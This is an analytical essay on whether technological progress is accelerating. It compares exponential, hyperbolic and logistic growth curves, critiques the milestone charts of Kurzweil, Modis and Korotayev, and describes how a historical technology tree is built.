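# The compression of technological progress and what technology trees show about it

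## What it means for technological progress to be compressed

Technological progress is compressed when the same amount of change happens in less time. In *Technology over the long run* (Our World in Data, 2023), the economist Max Roser shows this on a timeline from the first stone tools to the present. By his dates, our ancestors were using stone tools about 3.4 million years ago and took another 2.4 million years to control fire. Farming, writing and the wheel all came within the last 12,000 years, with farming several thousand years before the other two. The Wright brothers made the first powered flight in 1903, and it lasted less than a minute. Astronauts landed on the Moon 66 years later, within the lifetimes of many people who had been alive for that flight.

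The early dates are uncertain. The date for stone tools comes from cut marks on two fossil bones from Ethiopia. The date for fire comes from burned bone and plant ash in a South African cave. This is the earliest secure evidence of fire use, which may have begun earlier. Still, an error of a few hundred thousand years in these dates would not change the pattern.

If the history of technology were drawn to scale on a strip of paper ten metres long, each millimetre would cover 340 years. Fire would appear about seven metres along and farming three and a half centimetres from the right-hand edge. Everything since 1800, including railways, electric light, aircraft and computers, would fall within the last two-thirds of a millimetre. Roser made room for recent inventions by changing the scale. He drew the first millions of years as a spiral with 200,000 years to the turn, unrolled it for the last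 12,000 years, and stretched it again from 1800 onwards. He interprets the crowding at the recent end as a continuous acceleration, which artificial intelligence might carry further. Whether the crowding does show acceleration depends on what one counts and in what units.

### Four claims under one word

People who speak of compression may mean that inventors produce more inventions per year than they used to. Charts of milestones (inventions or discoveries that someone has judged important enough to put on a dated list) bear most directly on this claim. Others may mean that the invention lag, the time between an invention becoming technically possible and someone making it, has shortened. Measuring this lag requires knowing what each invention depended on, which a technology tree shows. People may also mean that diffusion, the spread of a technology from first use to widespread use, has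 become faster. And some mean that the results of technology change faster than before, including output, incomes, health and daily life.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. If twice as many engineers work on twice as many problems, inventions per year double, but the lag between an invention becoming possible and being made may stay the same. A shorter lag raises the number of inventions per year only temporarily. If lags fall from fifty years to ten, a backlog of forty years' worth of inventions is cleared, and then inventions again come at the rate at which they become possible. A new appliance can spread faster than an older one did because households are richer, even if nobody is inventing more. Output can grow because firms build more factories of a familiar type, and it can stagnate while inventors keep producing trivial inventions.

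The 66 years from the first flight to the Moon landing are good evidence that engineers went quickly from one machine to a far more capable one. They provide no evidence about diffusion, since hardly anyone has been to the Moon, and very little about living conditions.

Roser measures technological change against the human lifetime. For most of history, he argues, the technologies people got used to in childhood were still central to their lives in old age, whereas recent generations have seen technologies that were unimaginable in their youth become common. This measure is reasonable, but it mixes the claims together, because a technology has to appear, spread and affect ordinary life within about seventy years. Faster diffusion alone could produce that experience, and so could a higher rate of invention.

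### Counting by hundreds and counting by doublings

Even if one sticks to the number of inventions, the answer depends on the unit. Let N be the number of inventions that people have made so far, and suppose that N grows by a constant percentage each year. This is exponential growth:

N = N₀·e^(gt)

Here N₀ is the number at the start, t is the number of years since then, g is the growth rate and e is a constant, about 2.718. If there are 100 inventions at the start and the number grows by 2 per cent a year, progress looks greatly compressed when counted by hundreds: the second hundred takes 35 years, the third 20, the tenth 5, and the hundredth about six months.

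The same history that looks compressed on the first count looks steady when counted by doublings. Going from 100 to 200 takes 35 years, as does going from 200 to 400 or from 5,000 to 10,000, because the doubling time is 0.69/g, which does not depend on N.

Both ways of counting are valid. Counting by hundreds makes sense if the ten-thousandth invention adds as much to human life as the hundredth did, while counting by doublings makes sense if what matters is how much an invention adds in proportion to everything people already have. People who disagree about whether progress is accelerating are often counting differently without saying so.

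The choice also matters for Roser's nearly empty timeline. Under exponential growth, half of all inventions so far always fall within the latest doubling time, so a timeline drawn in 1900 or 2100 would have the same crowding at its right-hand edge. We would expect this crowding whether the percentage growth rate was rising or had always been constant.

Exponential growth can be slow. The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that human population grew roughly exponentially between 10,000 and 3000 BCE, taking about three thousand years to triple. At that pace, he points out, individuals would hardly have noticed any systematic change in their lifetimes.

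### Growth that runs into a date

Hyperbolic growth looks compressed on both counts. Its formula is

N = C/(T − t)

where C is a constant and T is a fixed date. As t approaches T, the bottom of the fraction shrinks towards zero and N grows without limit. For N to double, the time left until T has to halve, so the doubling time is (T − t)/2, half of whatever time remains. The yearly growth rate is 1/(T − t), which is the same thing as N/C: the percentage itself goes up in proportion to N.

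Suppose there are 100 inventions and T is 200 years away, which makes C equal to 20,000. The first doubling takes 100 years, the next 50, then 25, then 12.5. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so the total approaches 200 years but never reaches it. After ten doublings there are 102,400 inventions and 71 days left. After twenty there are about 105 million, and the next doubling takes less than an hour. At year 200 the formula divides by zero. An exponential whose first doubling also took 100 years would have reached 400 inventions by then and would continue to double every 100 years.

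Under the formula, the number of years left before a quantity becomes infinite is one divided by its current growth rate, so anyone who believes that a quantity is growing hyperbolically can work out the date from a single year's figures. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner did this for world population. In 1972 there were 3.73 billion people, and on his curve their number was growing by just under 1.9 per cent a year. One divided by that rate is 54 years, which gives 2026.

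Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors had already arrived at 2026 in a 1960 paper in *Science*, by fitting a curve to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. They gave the day as Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, at least partly as a joke. The curve predicted population well for decades. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who writes that the curve consistently beat conventional demographic projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the actual population began to fall below the curve around 1993.

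The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts that demographers objected that the human population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to make a baby. Since the hyperbola's doubling time is half the time left until its final date, it had to fail at least eighteen months before then. It failed much earlier for a different reason. In news.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev attributes the acceleration mainly to falling death rates, above all among children. Once few children died, further declines could add little growth, and meanwhile people came to want fewer children.

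Ediev also thinks the curve may reflect a real feedback loop, in which more people produce more knowledge, knowledge improves survival, and better survival means more people. Yakovenko models this loop with a variable for knowledge, technology and infrastructure that grows in proportion both to itself and to the number of people. If his equations are right, technology should have followed much the same hyperbola as population. But Yakovenko fits his curves to population and carbon dioxide levels, not to any count of technologies, so for technology the loop remains a hypothesis.

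The date is also less certain than a formula makes it look. Yakovenko finds that the fast hyperbola describes population only from about 1700 to 2000. The slower curve that fits the preceding eleven thousand years also runs to infinity, but in the year 3130. An analyst with perfect data in 1700 would have been off by eleven centuries, because the Industrial Revolution changed the curve. Extrapolation can also err in the opposite direction. Birchenall notes that an observer in 200 BCE who projected Neolithic trends forward would have expected today's population by the year 1000. He applies the same caution to forecasts about technology and artificial intelligence, where current progress may be real and important without accelerating forever. His caution seems right, but it is only a reason to distrust the date and doesn't imply that growth will slow soon.

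### Growth that levels off

Logistic growth has a ceiling, K. The formula is

N = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where r is the growth rate at the very beginning and m is the date at which N reaches half of K. The curve is S-shaped: it climbs slowly, then steeply, then flattens out just under the ceiling. Its percentage growth in any year is r·(1 − N/K), so growth slackens as the ceiling gets nearer. Yakovenko points out how close this is to the runaway case. Change the minus sign in that expression to a plus, and growth speeds up as N rises and reaches infinity at a finite date.

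While the number of inventions N is small compared with the ceiling K, the term N/K hardly matters and the curve is practically exponential. The logistic curve lies below the exponential it started on by the fraction N/K. With 500 inventions so far, the shortfall is 5 per cent if the ceiling is 10,000 and 0.5 per cent if it is 100,000. A count of historical inventions is very unlikely to be accurate to 5 per cent, let alone 0.5 per cent, so early data cannot show where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

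The middle of the curve is also misleading. The number of new inventions per year rises until the midpoint, where it peaks, but the percentage growth rate falls from the start and is down to half of r by then. People living at the midpoint would have good reason to feel that progress had never been so fast, even though less than one doubling remained.

### What each curve implies for the next decades

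Suppose the stock of inventions is 100 today and is growing by 2 per cent a year. All three curves can match that level and growth rate. The table shows how each curve continues from there, assuming the logistic curve is at its midpoint today.

| Years from now | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 125 | 120 |
| 20 | 149 | 167 | 138 |
| 40 | 223 | 500 | 166 |
| 49 | 266 | 5,000 | 175 |

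After ten years the totals are within about 4 per cent of one another, so watching the total for a decade would do little to show which curve is right. The growth rates separate sooner. By then growth is still 2 per cent a year on the exponential, but 2.5 per cent on the hyperbola and 1.6 per cent on the logistic curve. World population followed the same pattern. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts the peak in its growth rate at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, thirty years before the total fell behind von Foerster's formula. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says of von Foerster, "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right."

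If technological progress is exponential at this rate, the next 35 years will bring as many inventions as all of history so far, and the 35 years after that will bring twice that many. That would be a great deal of change, but it would follow the same pattern throughout, with no special date.

If growth is hyperbolic, the next doubling takes 25 years and the one after it takes twelve and a half. Growth must then fall below the hyperbolic curve within fifty years, because the number of inventions can't become infinite. The formula doesn't predict what happens after that. For population, Yakovenko forecasts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, while the United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Popular Science's figure of around 8.3 billion for 2026 is already above Yakovenko's peak, although the World Bank series he uses is slightly lower than the UN's.

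If progress is logistic and at its midpoint, each coming decade will add fewer inventions than the one before, and the total will never quite double again. If progress is still far below its logistic ceiling, the next few decades will look like exponential growth.

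## Lists of milestones and the curves fitted to them

To decide which of these curves technology has followed, most writers have taken dates from lists of milestones and looked at how the gaps between entries shrink. The American historian Henry Adams tried a version of this in his 1909 essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. He supposed that a mechanical age had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, and that the length of each age in years is the square root of the length of the one before. That gave an electrical age of about 17 years and a final one of about four, so human thought would reach its limit in 1921. Adams added that if the mechanical age ran for another hundred years, the limit would fall in 2025.

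In 1946 the designer Buckminster Fuller published a chart of when chemists discovered each element, which he took as a picture of accelerating knowledge. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled talking with his colleague John von Neumann about technological progress, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula breaks down, as the formula for a hyperbola does where it requires division by zero. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis reads the words "gives the appearance" as a hint of an illusion.

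In *Mindsteps to the Cosmos* (1983), the astronomer Gerald Hawkins listed "mindsteps", irreversible changes in how people see their place in the universe. He tied them to inventions such as writing, printing and the telescope, and fitted an equation to the waits between them. He forecast new mindsteps in 2021, 2045 and 2051, and a limit in 2053. The wait from 2021 to 2045 is 24 years, and the next is a quarter of that, 6 years. If the pattern continues, the following waits are 18 months and four and a half months, and all the waits after 2021 add up to 32 years, which gives the 2053 limit. Historians don't agree on any change of world view that arrived in 2021. The AI chatbots that came into wide use from late 2022 could charitably be counted as a near miss, but the definition of a mindstep is so loose that it is hard to say what would have counted as a failure.

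### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave the idea its best-known form. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution builds on its own results, because the more capable methods from one stage go into making the next. Its rate of progress therefore grows exponentially.
2. The "returns" of the process, such as speed or performance per dollar, grow exponentially too.
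3. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and this makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially.
4. Biological evolution is a process of this kind, and technology continues it.
5. Any particular method yields exponential growth only until its potential runs out. A new method then replaces it and the growth goes on.

His main evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology in this series, after gears, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

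Computing illustrates the fifth premise well, but it is only one technology. A LessWrong essay, *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, argues that Kurzweil leaves out plenty of technologies that have violated his law. The cruising speed of airliners, for example, has hardly changed since the 1960s.

The first premise also doesn't lead to its conclusion without further assumptions. Progress that builds on earlier progress can be exponential, hyperbolic if the feedback is stronger, or logistic if each step is harder than the last. Modis disputes the fifth premise, which is meant to rule out the logistic case. He argues that a series of small S-curves adds up to a larger S-curve, which also flattens. He may be right, but his own estimates of ceilings have not held up well. In 2005 he concluded that Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling, at 72 per cent of the population,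 but more than nine in ten Americans now use the Internet.

Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. From this he concluded that 100 years of progress at the 2001 rate would take 25 years, and that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years' worth. Both figures follow from assigning each decade the rate reached at its end. If the rate doubles smoothly instead, the 100 years of progress take 30 years and the total for the century is just under 15,000. The difference matters little to his argument, which depends on there being a single "rate of progress" that doubles.

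He supports this with a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line. The gap to the next milestone is hundreds of millions of years for milestones from a billion years ago, and decades for those from a century ago. Kurzweil titled a version of this chart "Countdown to Singularity" in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

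### Modis's canonical milestones

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis says that the charts in Kurzweil's book present data that Modis had collected himself and from which he had drawn the opposite conclusion. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he had accused Kurzweil of failing to define terms precisely, verify the data and estimate uncertainty.

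The data go back to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002), which gathered 13 lists of turning points in the history of the universe. They include the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, one by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and one by Modis himself. Modis sorted the lists' 302 dates into time bins that are wider for earlier periods, chose the widths so that each bin contained one cluster of dates, and took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical" milestone. This gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. The procedure itself helps produce the pattern he was looking for, because it merges two events a hundred thousand years apart if they are old enough but keeps two twentieth-century events separate even if they are only fifty years apart.

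Modis wanted to measure how much complexity each milestone added to the world. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important, since each was of the very highest importance. The complexity added by milestone i is therefore

ΔCᵢ = I/ΔTᵢ

where I is the importance, the same for all, and ΔTᵢ is the number of years to the next milestone. With I set to 1, a milestone followed by a gap of 46 years scores 1/46, or about 0.022.

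"Complexity" in this sense is just the reciprocal of the number of years until the next milestone. Modis didn't measure anything else about the steam engine or the transistor. A milestone's score therefore also depends on which others are on the list. In his recent lists, the Internet (1995) is followed by AI (2023), so it scores 1/28. Adding the smartphone at 2007 would more than double the Internet's score, to 1/12.

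Modis fitted two curves to the scores, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the yearly growth of a logistic, using each milestone's number in the sequence in place of calendar time. He reported a confidence level of 70 per cent for the logistic and 30 per cent for the exponential. Each figure is roughly the chance that random error alone would produce a misfit at least that large, not the probability that the curve is correct, so by the usual standards both curves are acceptable. Modis later noted that the two differ noticeably only at the most recent data point, so the evidence for a slowdown was one late milestone, the Internet. It arrived about 45 years after the cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, compared with about 29 years on the exponential curve.

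The two curves gave very different forecasts, though. The logistic put the next milestone 38 years after the Internet, around 2033, with gaps of 45 and 69 years after that. The exponential gave gaps of 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years, with all future milestones arriving within 26 years. It predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis (2020) counted none in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. His 2024 paper adds two more that were due in 2020 and 2021, and finds no milestones to match those either.

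The exponential seems to have failed on Modis's count. But the same person made the list, fitted the curves and decided what had happened since, without a rule fixed in advance. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, then did count a new milestone. He dated AI to 2023, ten years ahead of the logistic forecast. That put it 28 years after the Internet, where the logistic had predicted 38 years and the exponential 13, so the logistic did somewhat better. If he had dated AI to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins, the gap would have been 17 years and the exponential would have come closer. The choice of 2023 is defensible because Modis dates a milestone by when society began to feel it, but with only fourteen points on the list, doubt about the last one matters.

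The 2025 paper leaves out the early universe and starts with the control of fire. It groups 128 milestones into 14 clusters. Its sources include three of the 2002 lists and 25 milestones that Modis got from ChatGPT and then checked and edited. The new fit gives AI a score between 0.0350 and 0.0363. The inverse of that score is the wait until the next milestone, about 28 years, which puts it around 2050 to 2052. The two after that would follow around 2085 to 2092 and 2142 to 2163. On this view, the pace of change is at its peak now.

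The fitted curve peaks at milestone 13.7, but the scores stop at milestone 13 because AI has no score until the next milestone arrives. Every measured point is therefore on the rising side of the curve, and the decline is extrapolated. The last five gaps between milestones are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, which may be the start of a levelling off. However, the gaps also hardly shrank around the time of the Roman Empire, from 1,121 years to 928, and the shrinking resumed afterwards. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) repeats the forecast but reasonably describes the approach as a heuristic indicator rather than a precise measure.

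### Korotayev's hyperbola

Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reanalysed the 2002 milestones with a step he took from the physicist Alexander Panov. Instead of plotting the gap after each milestone, he plotted one divided by the gap, which is the rate in milestones per year. He then searched for the final date that gave the best fit, and arrived at

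y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where y is the rate and t is the calendar year. R², a measure of fit that is 1 when a curve passes through every point, came to 0.999. The formula gives about one milestone a century in 1829 and one per thousand years in the year 29.

Korotayev points out that Kurzweil described his own chart wrongly. A straight line on those axes is a hyperbola, whereas an exponential has no singularity. Modis's curve is also a hyperbola in calendar years, and is exponential only in the milestone number. Each of its gaps is 47 per cent of the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite time, as Hawkins's did. The constant 2.054 gives nearly the same ratio, since it makes each gap about 49 per cent of the time remaining.

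Taken literally, the formula predicts between four and five milestones from 2000 to 2026. Modis counts one, but someone who also counted smartphones, CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines would get four, and the lists include no rule for deciding which count is right. Korotayev does not expect a singularity. He notes that world population stopped following its own hyperbolic curve well before the curve's final date, and he interprets 2029 as roughly when global development will start to slow.

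The high R² is weak evidence of a close fit, because the milestones span about eight powers of ten, from billions of years ago to decades ago. On logarithmic axes, points spread over that range can miss the line by about 20 per cent on average and still give an R² of 0.999. The date 2029 also depends on very few of the milestones, because moving it by twenty years greatly changes the predicted rate in 1950 but barely changes the rate ten thousand years ago.

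Panov compiled a separate list in Moscow without knowing of Modis's work in Geneva, and applying the same procedure to it gives 2027. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) compares the two lists for the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago and finds that they match only weakly. For instance, Modis's list dates fire to 325,000 years ago and Panov's to 650,000. Korotayev says he had serious doubts about how both men chose and dated their events, and began to take the work seriously only when two such different lists gave almost the same curve.

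### How a steady history can look like an accelerating one

The same curve can come from the way people remember. Suppose that important inventions have always arrived at a steady rate, but that an invention's chance of getting onto a list is inversely proportional to its age. A compiler is then half as likely to name something from 2,000 years ago as something equally important from 1,000 years ago. If a is the age in years, the list will contain k/a events per year at that age, where k is a constant. Adding these up between two ages a₁ and a₂ gives

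number of listed events = k·ln(a₂/a₁)

The number of entries from a period depends only on the ratio of the ages at its start and end. The period from 10 to 100 years ago has 2.3k entries, and so does the period from 100,000 to a million years ago, which is ten thousand times as long.

At age a, the typical gap between listed events is a/k. Plotted against age on logarithmic axes, the gap forms a straight line sloping at 45 degrees, as in Kurzweil's chart. An event's age is the date of the list, D, minus the date of the event, t, so the rate of listed events is k/(D − t). This is Korotayev's equation with D in place of 2029. Even if history has no acceleration, a list compiled in any year will show a singularity in that year.

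Korotayev's singularity falls nearly thirty years after the date of the list, but a small change to the assumption can account for the difference. Memory may fade little over the first few decades. If the chance of including an event *a* years old is proportional to 1/(*a* + 29), little changes for older events, and the singularity moves to 29 years after the date of the list.

The milestones in Modis's 2026 paper fit this pattern closely. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his dates.

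| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Gap as share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of fire | 700,000 | 400,000 | 57% |
| *Homo sapiens*, speech | 300,000 | 200,000 | 67% |
| Burial of the dead | 100,000 | 60,000 | 60% |
| Rock art | 40,000 | 29,930 | 75% |
| Agriculture, first cities | 10,070 | 4,620 | 46% |
| Wheel, writing | 5,450 | 2,914 | 53% |
| Classical thought | 2,536 | 1,121 | 44% |
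| Zero, decimals | 1,415 | 928 | 66% |
| Renaissance, printing | 487 | 287 | 59% |
| Industrial Revolution | 200 | 103 | 52% |
| Modern physics, cars, aircraft | 97 | 46 | 47% |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 51 | 46 | 90% |

The gaps between milestones shrink from 400,000 years to 46, but in every row except the last, the gap is between 44 and 75 per cent of the milestone's age. Each tenfold span of time, from 10–100 years before 2000 to 100,000–1,000,000 years before 2000, contains two or three milestones.

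The rate of invention almost certainly did rise, and this doesn't prove otherwise. Stone hand axes changed little for more than a million years, which archaeologists know from the axes themselves rather than from a list of great inventions. But a list mixes the real acceleration with the greater chance that a recent invention is listed. Suppose the true rate of invention a years ago varies as 1/a^p and the chance of being listed varies as 1/a^q. The rate on the list then varies as 1/a^(p+q), and Korotayev's fit shows only that p and q add up to about 1. If p is 1, all of the acceleration is real, and invention was a thousand times as fast a century ago as it was 100,000 years ago. If p is one half, it was about 32 times as fast.

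Modis raised this objection to his own work in 2012, when he wrote that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the pattern. He recalls that the editor objected vehemently to printing the passage. In his 2025 paper he answers that people should still remember the few most important milestones, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six since the Renaissance, which is too recent for anything so important to have been forgotten.

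The answer deals with ordinary forgetting, since people still remember inventions like the steam engine. But compilers also have to decide where one milestone ends and the next begins, and they divide the recent past more finely. Modis counts agriculture and the first cities as a single milestone, although Sagan's calendar, one of his sources, puts them 7,000 years apart. He would be unlikely to merge the printing press with the Internet, which are about 500 years apart. Uneven preservation adds to the problem, because stone tools last while most work in wood, hide and fibre has rotted away.

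### What a longer line and more lists can add

In 2005 Washington Monthly's *THE SINGULARITY* pointed out that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present. It extended the line to the previous month, which implied that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that a line on logarithmic axes should not be extended. He wrote that the chart was meant only to show that the process had accelerated in the past, and that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis.

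He was right about the axes. On a logarithmic scale of age, the present is infinitely far away, so the line can always continue from a year ago to a week ago to an hour ago. The same extrapolation would have given weekly inventions in 1905 as well. But his concession means that the "Countdown to Singularity" chart does not count down to any date. It can only show past acceleration, which fading memory calls into question.

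Kurzweil answered the charge of bias by arguing that many independent lists show the same trend. *The Singularity Is Near* includes a plot of fifteen of them. Modis likewise argued that combining 13 lists greatly reduces the uncertainty. Combining lists does reduce errors that differ from one compiler to the next. If one compiler dates agriculture too early and another too late, their errors partly cancel, and averaging 13 independent lists cuts the random error to about 28 per cent of that in a single list. But averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the compilers share. If every list thins out in proportion to age, the average will too, however many lists are combined.

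The lists are also less independent than their number suggests, especially for recent times. Of the 12 that Modis collected from others, only Sagan's covers the twentieth century, and Modis thought its entries followed the divisions of the calendar more than the spacing of events. He wrote his own list partly to cover that period better, and he acknowledged that the other 12 had influenced it. So the recent end of the curve, which determines the date of any singularity or slowdown, came largely from him. ChatGPT also adds little independent evidence, because it was trained on the same kind of books and timelines.

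Panov's list is more independent, but its agreement with Modis's doesn't establish that the acceleration is real. Both compilers could have got the same curve from different events because they were looking back from about the year 2000. The similar curve for world population is better evidence, because counting people doesn't require judging which events are important. But it covers only human history, so it can't explain why the same curve extends back billions of years before humans existed.

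Dates from different lists can also agree only loosely. When Modis fitted a logistic to 13 evolutionary transitions chosen by Richard Coren, the peak came out around 1860 instead of 1990. Modis called this exceptionally good agreement for such a coarse list, though he also thought it fortuitous. A difference of 130 years is negligible on a scale of billions of years, but it is far too large for judging whether change is slowing now.

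Comparing lists compiled in different periods would be a better test than adding more lists from the same period. A list compiled in 1900 should point to about the same date as one compiled in 2000 if the singularity is a real feature of history, but to an earlier date if it comes from the compilers' memory. Adams, writing in 1909, got 1921, but his scheme was so arbitrary that this is weak evidence. One could also compare how many events before 1800 each list contains, and count those missing from the newer list to measure directly how fast compilers drop older milestones.

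## How a historical technology tree is built and what it shows

A list of milestones gives the dates of inventions but not how one led to another, which is why Modis and Panov could get almost the same curve from events that hardly matched. A technology tree links each technology to the earlier ones it depended on. With those links, one can check whether the time between an invention and the ones that built on it has shortened, which is closer to what people mean by compression than dates crowding together on a chart.

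### From board game to database

Technology trees come from games. *Civilization* appeared as a board game in 1980, and Sid Meier's computer game of the same name made the idea popular from 1991. In *Civilization II*, as the librarian Trevor Owens explains, a player has to discover the Alphabet before Writing, and needs both Writing and a Code of Laws before starting on Literacy. Discoveries bring rewards, such as being able to build libraries after discovering Writing. Putting the Alphabet before Writing doesn't match history, since cuneiform writing is more than a thousand years older than the first alphabet.

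In an essay for Asterisk, Étienne Fortier-Dubois, a writer who evaluates AI systems for a living, repeats a story that Sid Meier made the technology tree for his game Civilization after only cursory research. Meier supposedly planned to replace it with a real one later, but kept the first version because the game was so much fun. Fortier-Dubois has been building a real one, the historical tech tree, which he released in May 2025.

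Fortier-Dubois's other model is *Connections*, a 1970s British television series in which the science historian James Burke traced chains of inventions across unrelated fields. A television programme can follow only one chain at a time, but some inventions, such as the astrolabe, belong to several. In the 2000s Burke started the Knowledge Web, a large network of people and ideas that included a route from Mozart to the helicopter. Its website is still online, but the application seems to be unavailable. Fortier-Dubois made his project smaller by leaving out people and ideas, and he placed everything on a timeline.

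### The compiler's rules

Fortier-Dubois defines a technology as "a piece of knowledge created intentionally by humans for a practical purpose" that also has some physical form. He admits that every part of the definition has exceptions. Vulcanised rubber was an accident, for instance, and software is hardly physical. The definition still excludes works of art, sports, philosophical ideas, political events and business models. It would also exclude two of Modis's milestones, the burial of the dead and classical thought.

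He also needed a rule for where one technology ends and the next begins. Something with its own Wikipedia page probably deserves an entry if it gave people a new capability and didn't just improve an existing design. The Benz car of 1885 gets an entry, but later car models don't. This keeps the project manageable but leaves out most gradual improvement. For example, a tree built this way doesn't show that solar panels have become more than 99 per cent cheaper since the mid-1970s. The tree also has little on diffusion, so of the four claims people make about compression, it is mainly relevant to those about the rate of invention and the invention lag.

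Fortier-Dubois dates ancient technologies by their earliest known evidence and modern ones by their first practical version. Deciding which version was the first practical one takes judgement. The Soviet scientist Oleg Losev made a working light-emitting diode (LED) in 1927, two American companies reinvented it in 1962, and Hewlett-Packard produced the first practical LED displays in 1968. The blue LED dates from 1993, so the gap between the first LED and the blue one is 66, 31 or 25 years, depending on which date is used for the first.

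The links between technologies include prerequisites, improvements and inspirations, according to the site's own description, which OEG Connect reproduces. The telegraph was a prerequisite for weather forecasting, because earlier messages travelled too slowly to arrive ahead of the weather. The flintlock improved on an earlier firing mechanism for guns. Inspiration is a looser connection. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen photographed Venus crossing the Sun with a camera whose rotating mechanism came from the Colt revolver. The revolver probably gave him the idea, but he could have found another way to take pictures in quick succession.

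In *Visual Chronology of Science & Discovery 2.0*, the engineer Boris Smus describes a similar tree, based on a book by Isaac Asimov and now online as invention.cards. It includes scientific discoveries as well as inventions. His links also have three meanings. One, unlike any on Fortier-Dubois's list, is that a technology can lead to another by making a resource scarce. Smus links bronze to ocean navigation because bronze needed tin, which was rare, and the search for tin took Phoenician sailors into the Atlantic. He mostly had to judge the links himself, and he calls them the shakiest part of his data.

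Smus's tree also gives a rough check on the pace of discovery. When he extended it from 1700 to 1850, the number of entries more than doubled, to 597. The rest of Asimov's book, up to 1993, has about 600 more. The total therefore doubled in less than 150 years before 1850 and in about 143 years after it. These doublings suggest fairly steady exponential growth, though the true growth was slower if Asimov, who chose the entries, knew or cared more about recent science.

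### The tree as a graph

A technology tree is a graph, which is a set of points, or nodes, with links between them. Each node is a technology, and each link points from an earlier technology to a later one. Strictly speaking, it is a directed acyclic graph and not a tree, because a technology can have several parents, unlike a branch, which grows out of a single larger one. The Wright brothers' aircraft, for example, used both an engine and a chain drive borrowed from bicycles.

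"Acyclic" means that the graph has no loops, so following the links forward never leads back to the starting point. The dates rule out loops because an invention can't depend on a later one. But real technologies improve one another. An accurate lathe needs an accurate screw, and machinists cut accurate screws on lathes. To draw this without a loop, one has to split the lathe and the screw into successive versions, each a little better than the last. Most of those versions wouldn't get a node under the rule about new capabilities. The graph therefore leaves out much of the feedback that Kurzweil considers the cause of acceleration.

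Two numbers describe a node's position. One is how many prerequisites it has, meaning how many links lead into it. (The graph doesn't separate true prerequisites from inspirations, so this counts both.) The other is its depth, the number of links in the longest chain leading to it:

depth = 0 for a node with no prerequisites

depth = 1 + the greatest depth among its prerequisites, for any other node

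If every step takes some minimum time, the deepest chain sets the shortest time in which people could have completed the whole sequence, as the critical path does in a building project.

The thermionic diode of 1904 was the first vacuum tube, from which radio, television and early electronic computers descend. In the New Books Network interview *The Universal Tech Tree*, Fortier-Dubois traces the diode back to glass blowing, which began in the Roman Levant in the first century BC. In 1857 the German glassblower Heinrich Geissler made a sealed glass tube of low-pressure gas that glowed when a current passed through it. People bought these tubes as novelties. Physicists developed them further and used one variant, the Crookes tube, to discover the electron in 1897. If we count glass blowing as depth 0, the Geissler tube has depth 1, the discovery of the electron 2 and the diode 3.

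The diode's depth depends on small decisions about how to draw the tree. If the Crookes tube has its own node between the Geissler tube and the electron, the diode moves to depth 4. One could also argue that the diode didn't need the discovery of the electron, because John Ambrose Fleming made it by adapting a light bulb, and Edison had noticed in the 1880s that current could cross the vacuum inside a bulb. If the only route runs from glass blowing through the light bulb, the diode has depth 2. The original result and both alternatives are defensible, so a rise in depth over time would mean little unless the compiler had drawn old and new technologies in equal detail.

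### What a year of new links did to the numbers

When Fortier-Dubois wrote his essay in 2025, the tree had just over 1,550 technologies and 1,700 connections. Downes (2025), in *Historical Tech Tree*, reports 1,919 technologies and 2,239 connections as of 15 July that year. By May 2026, according to the interview, the tree had 2,250 technologies and 3,000 connections.

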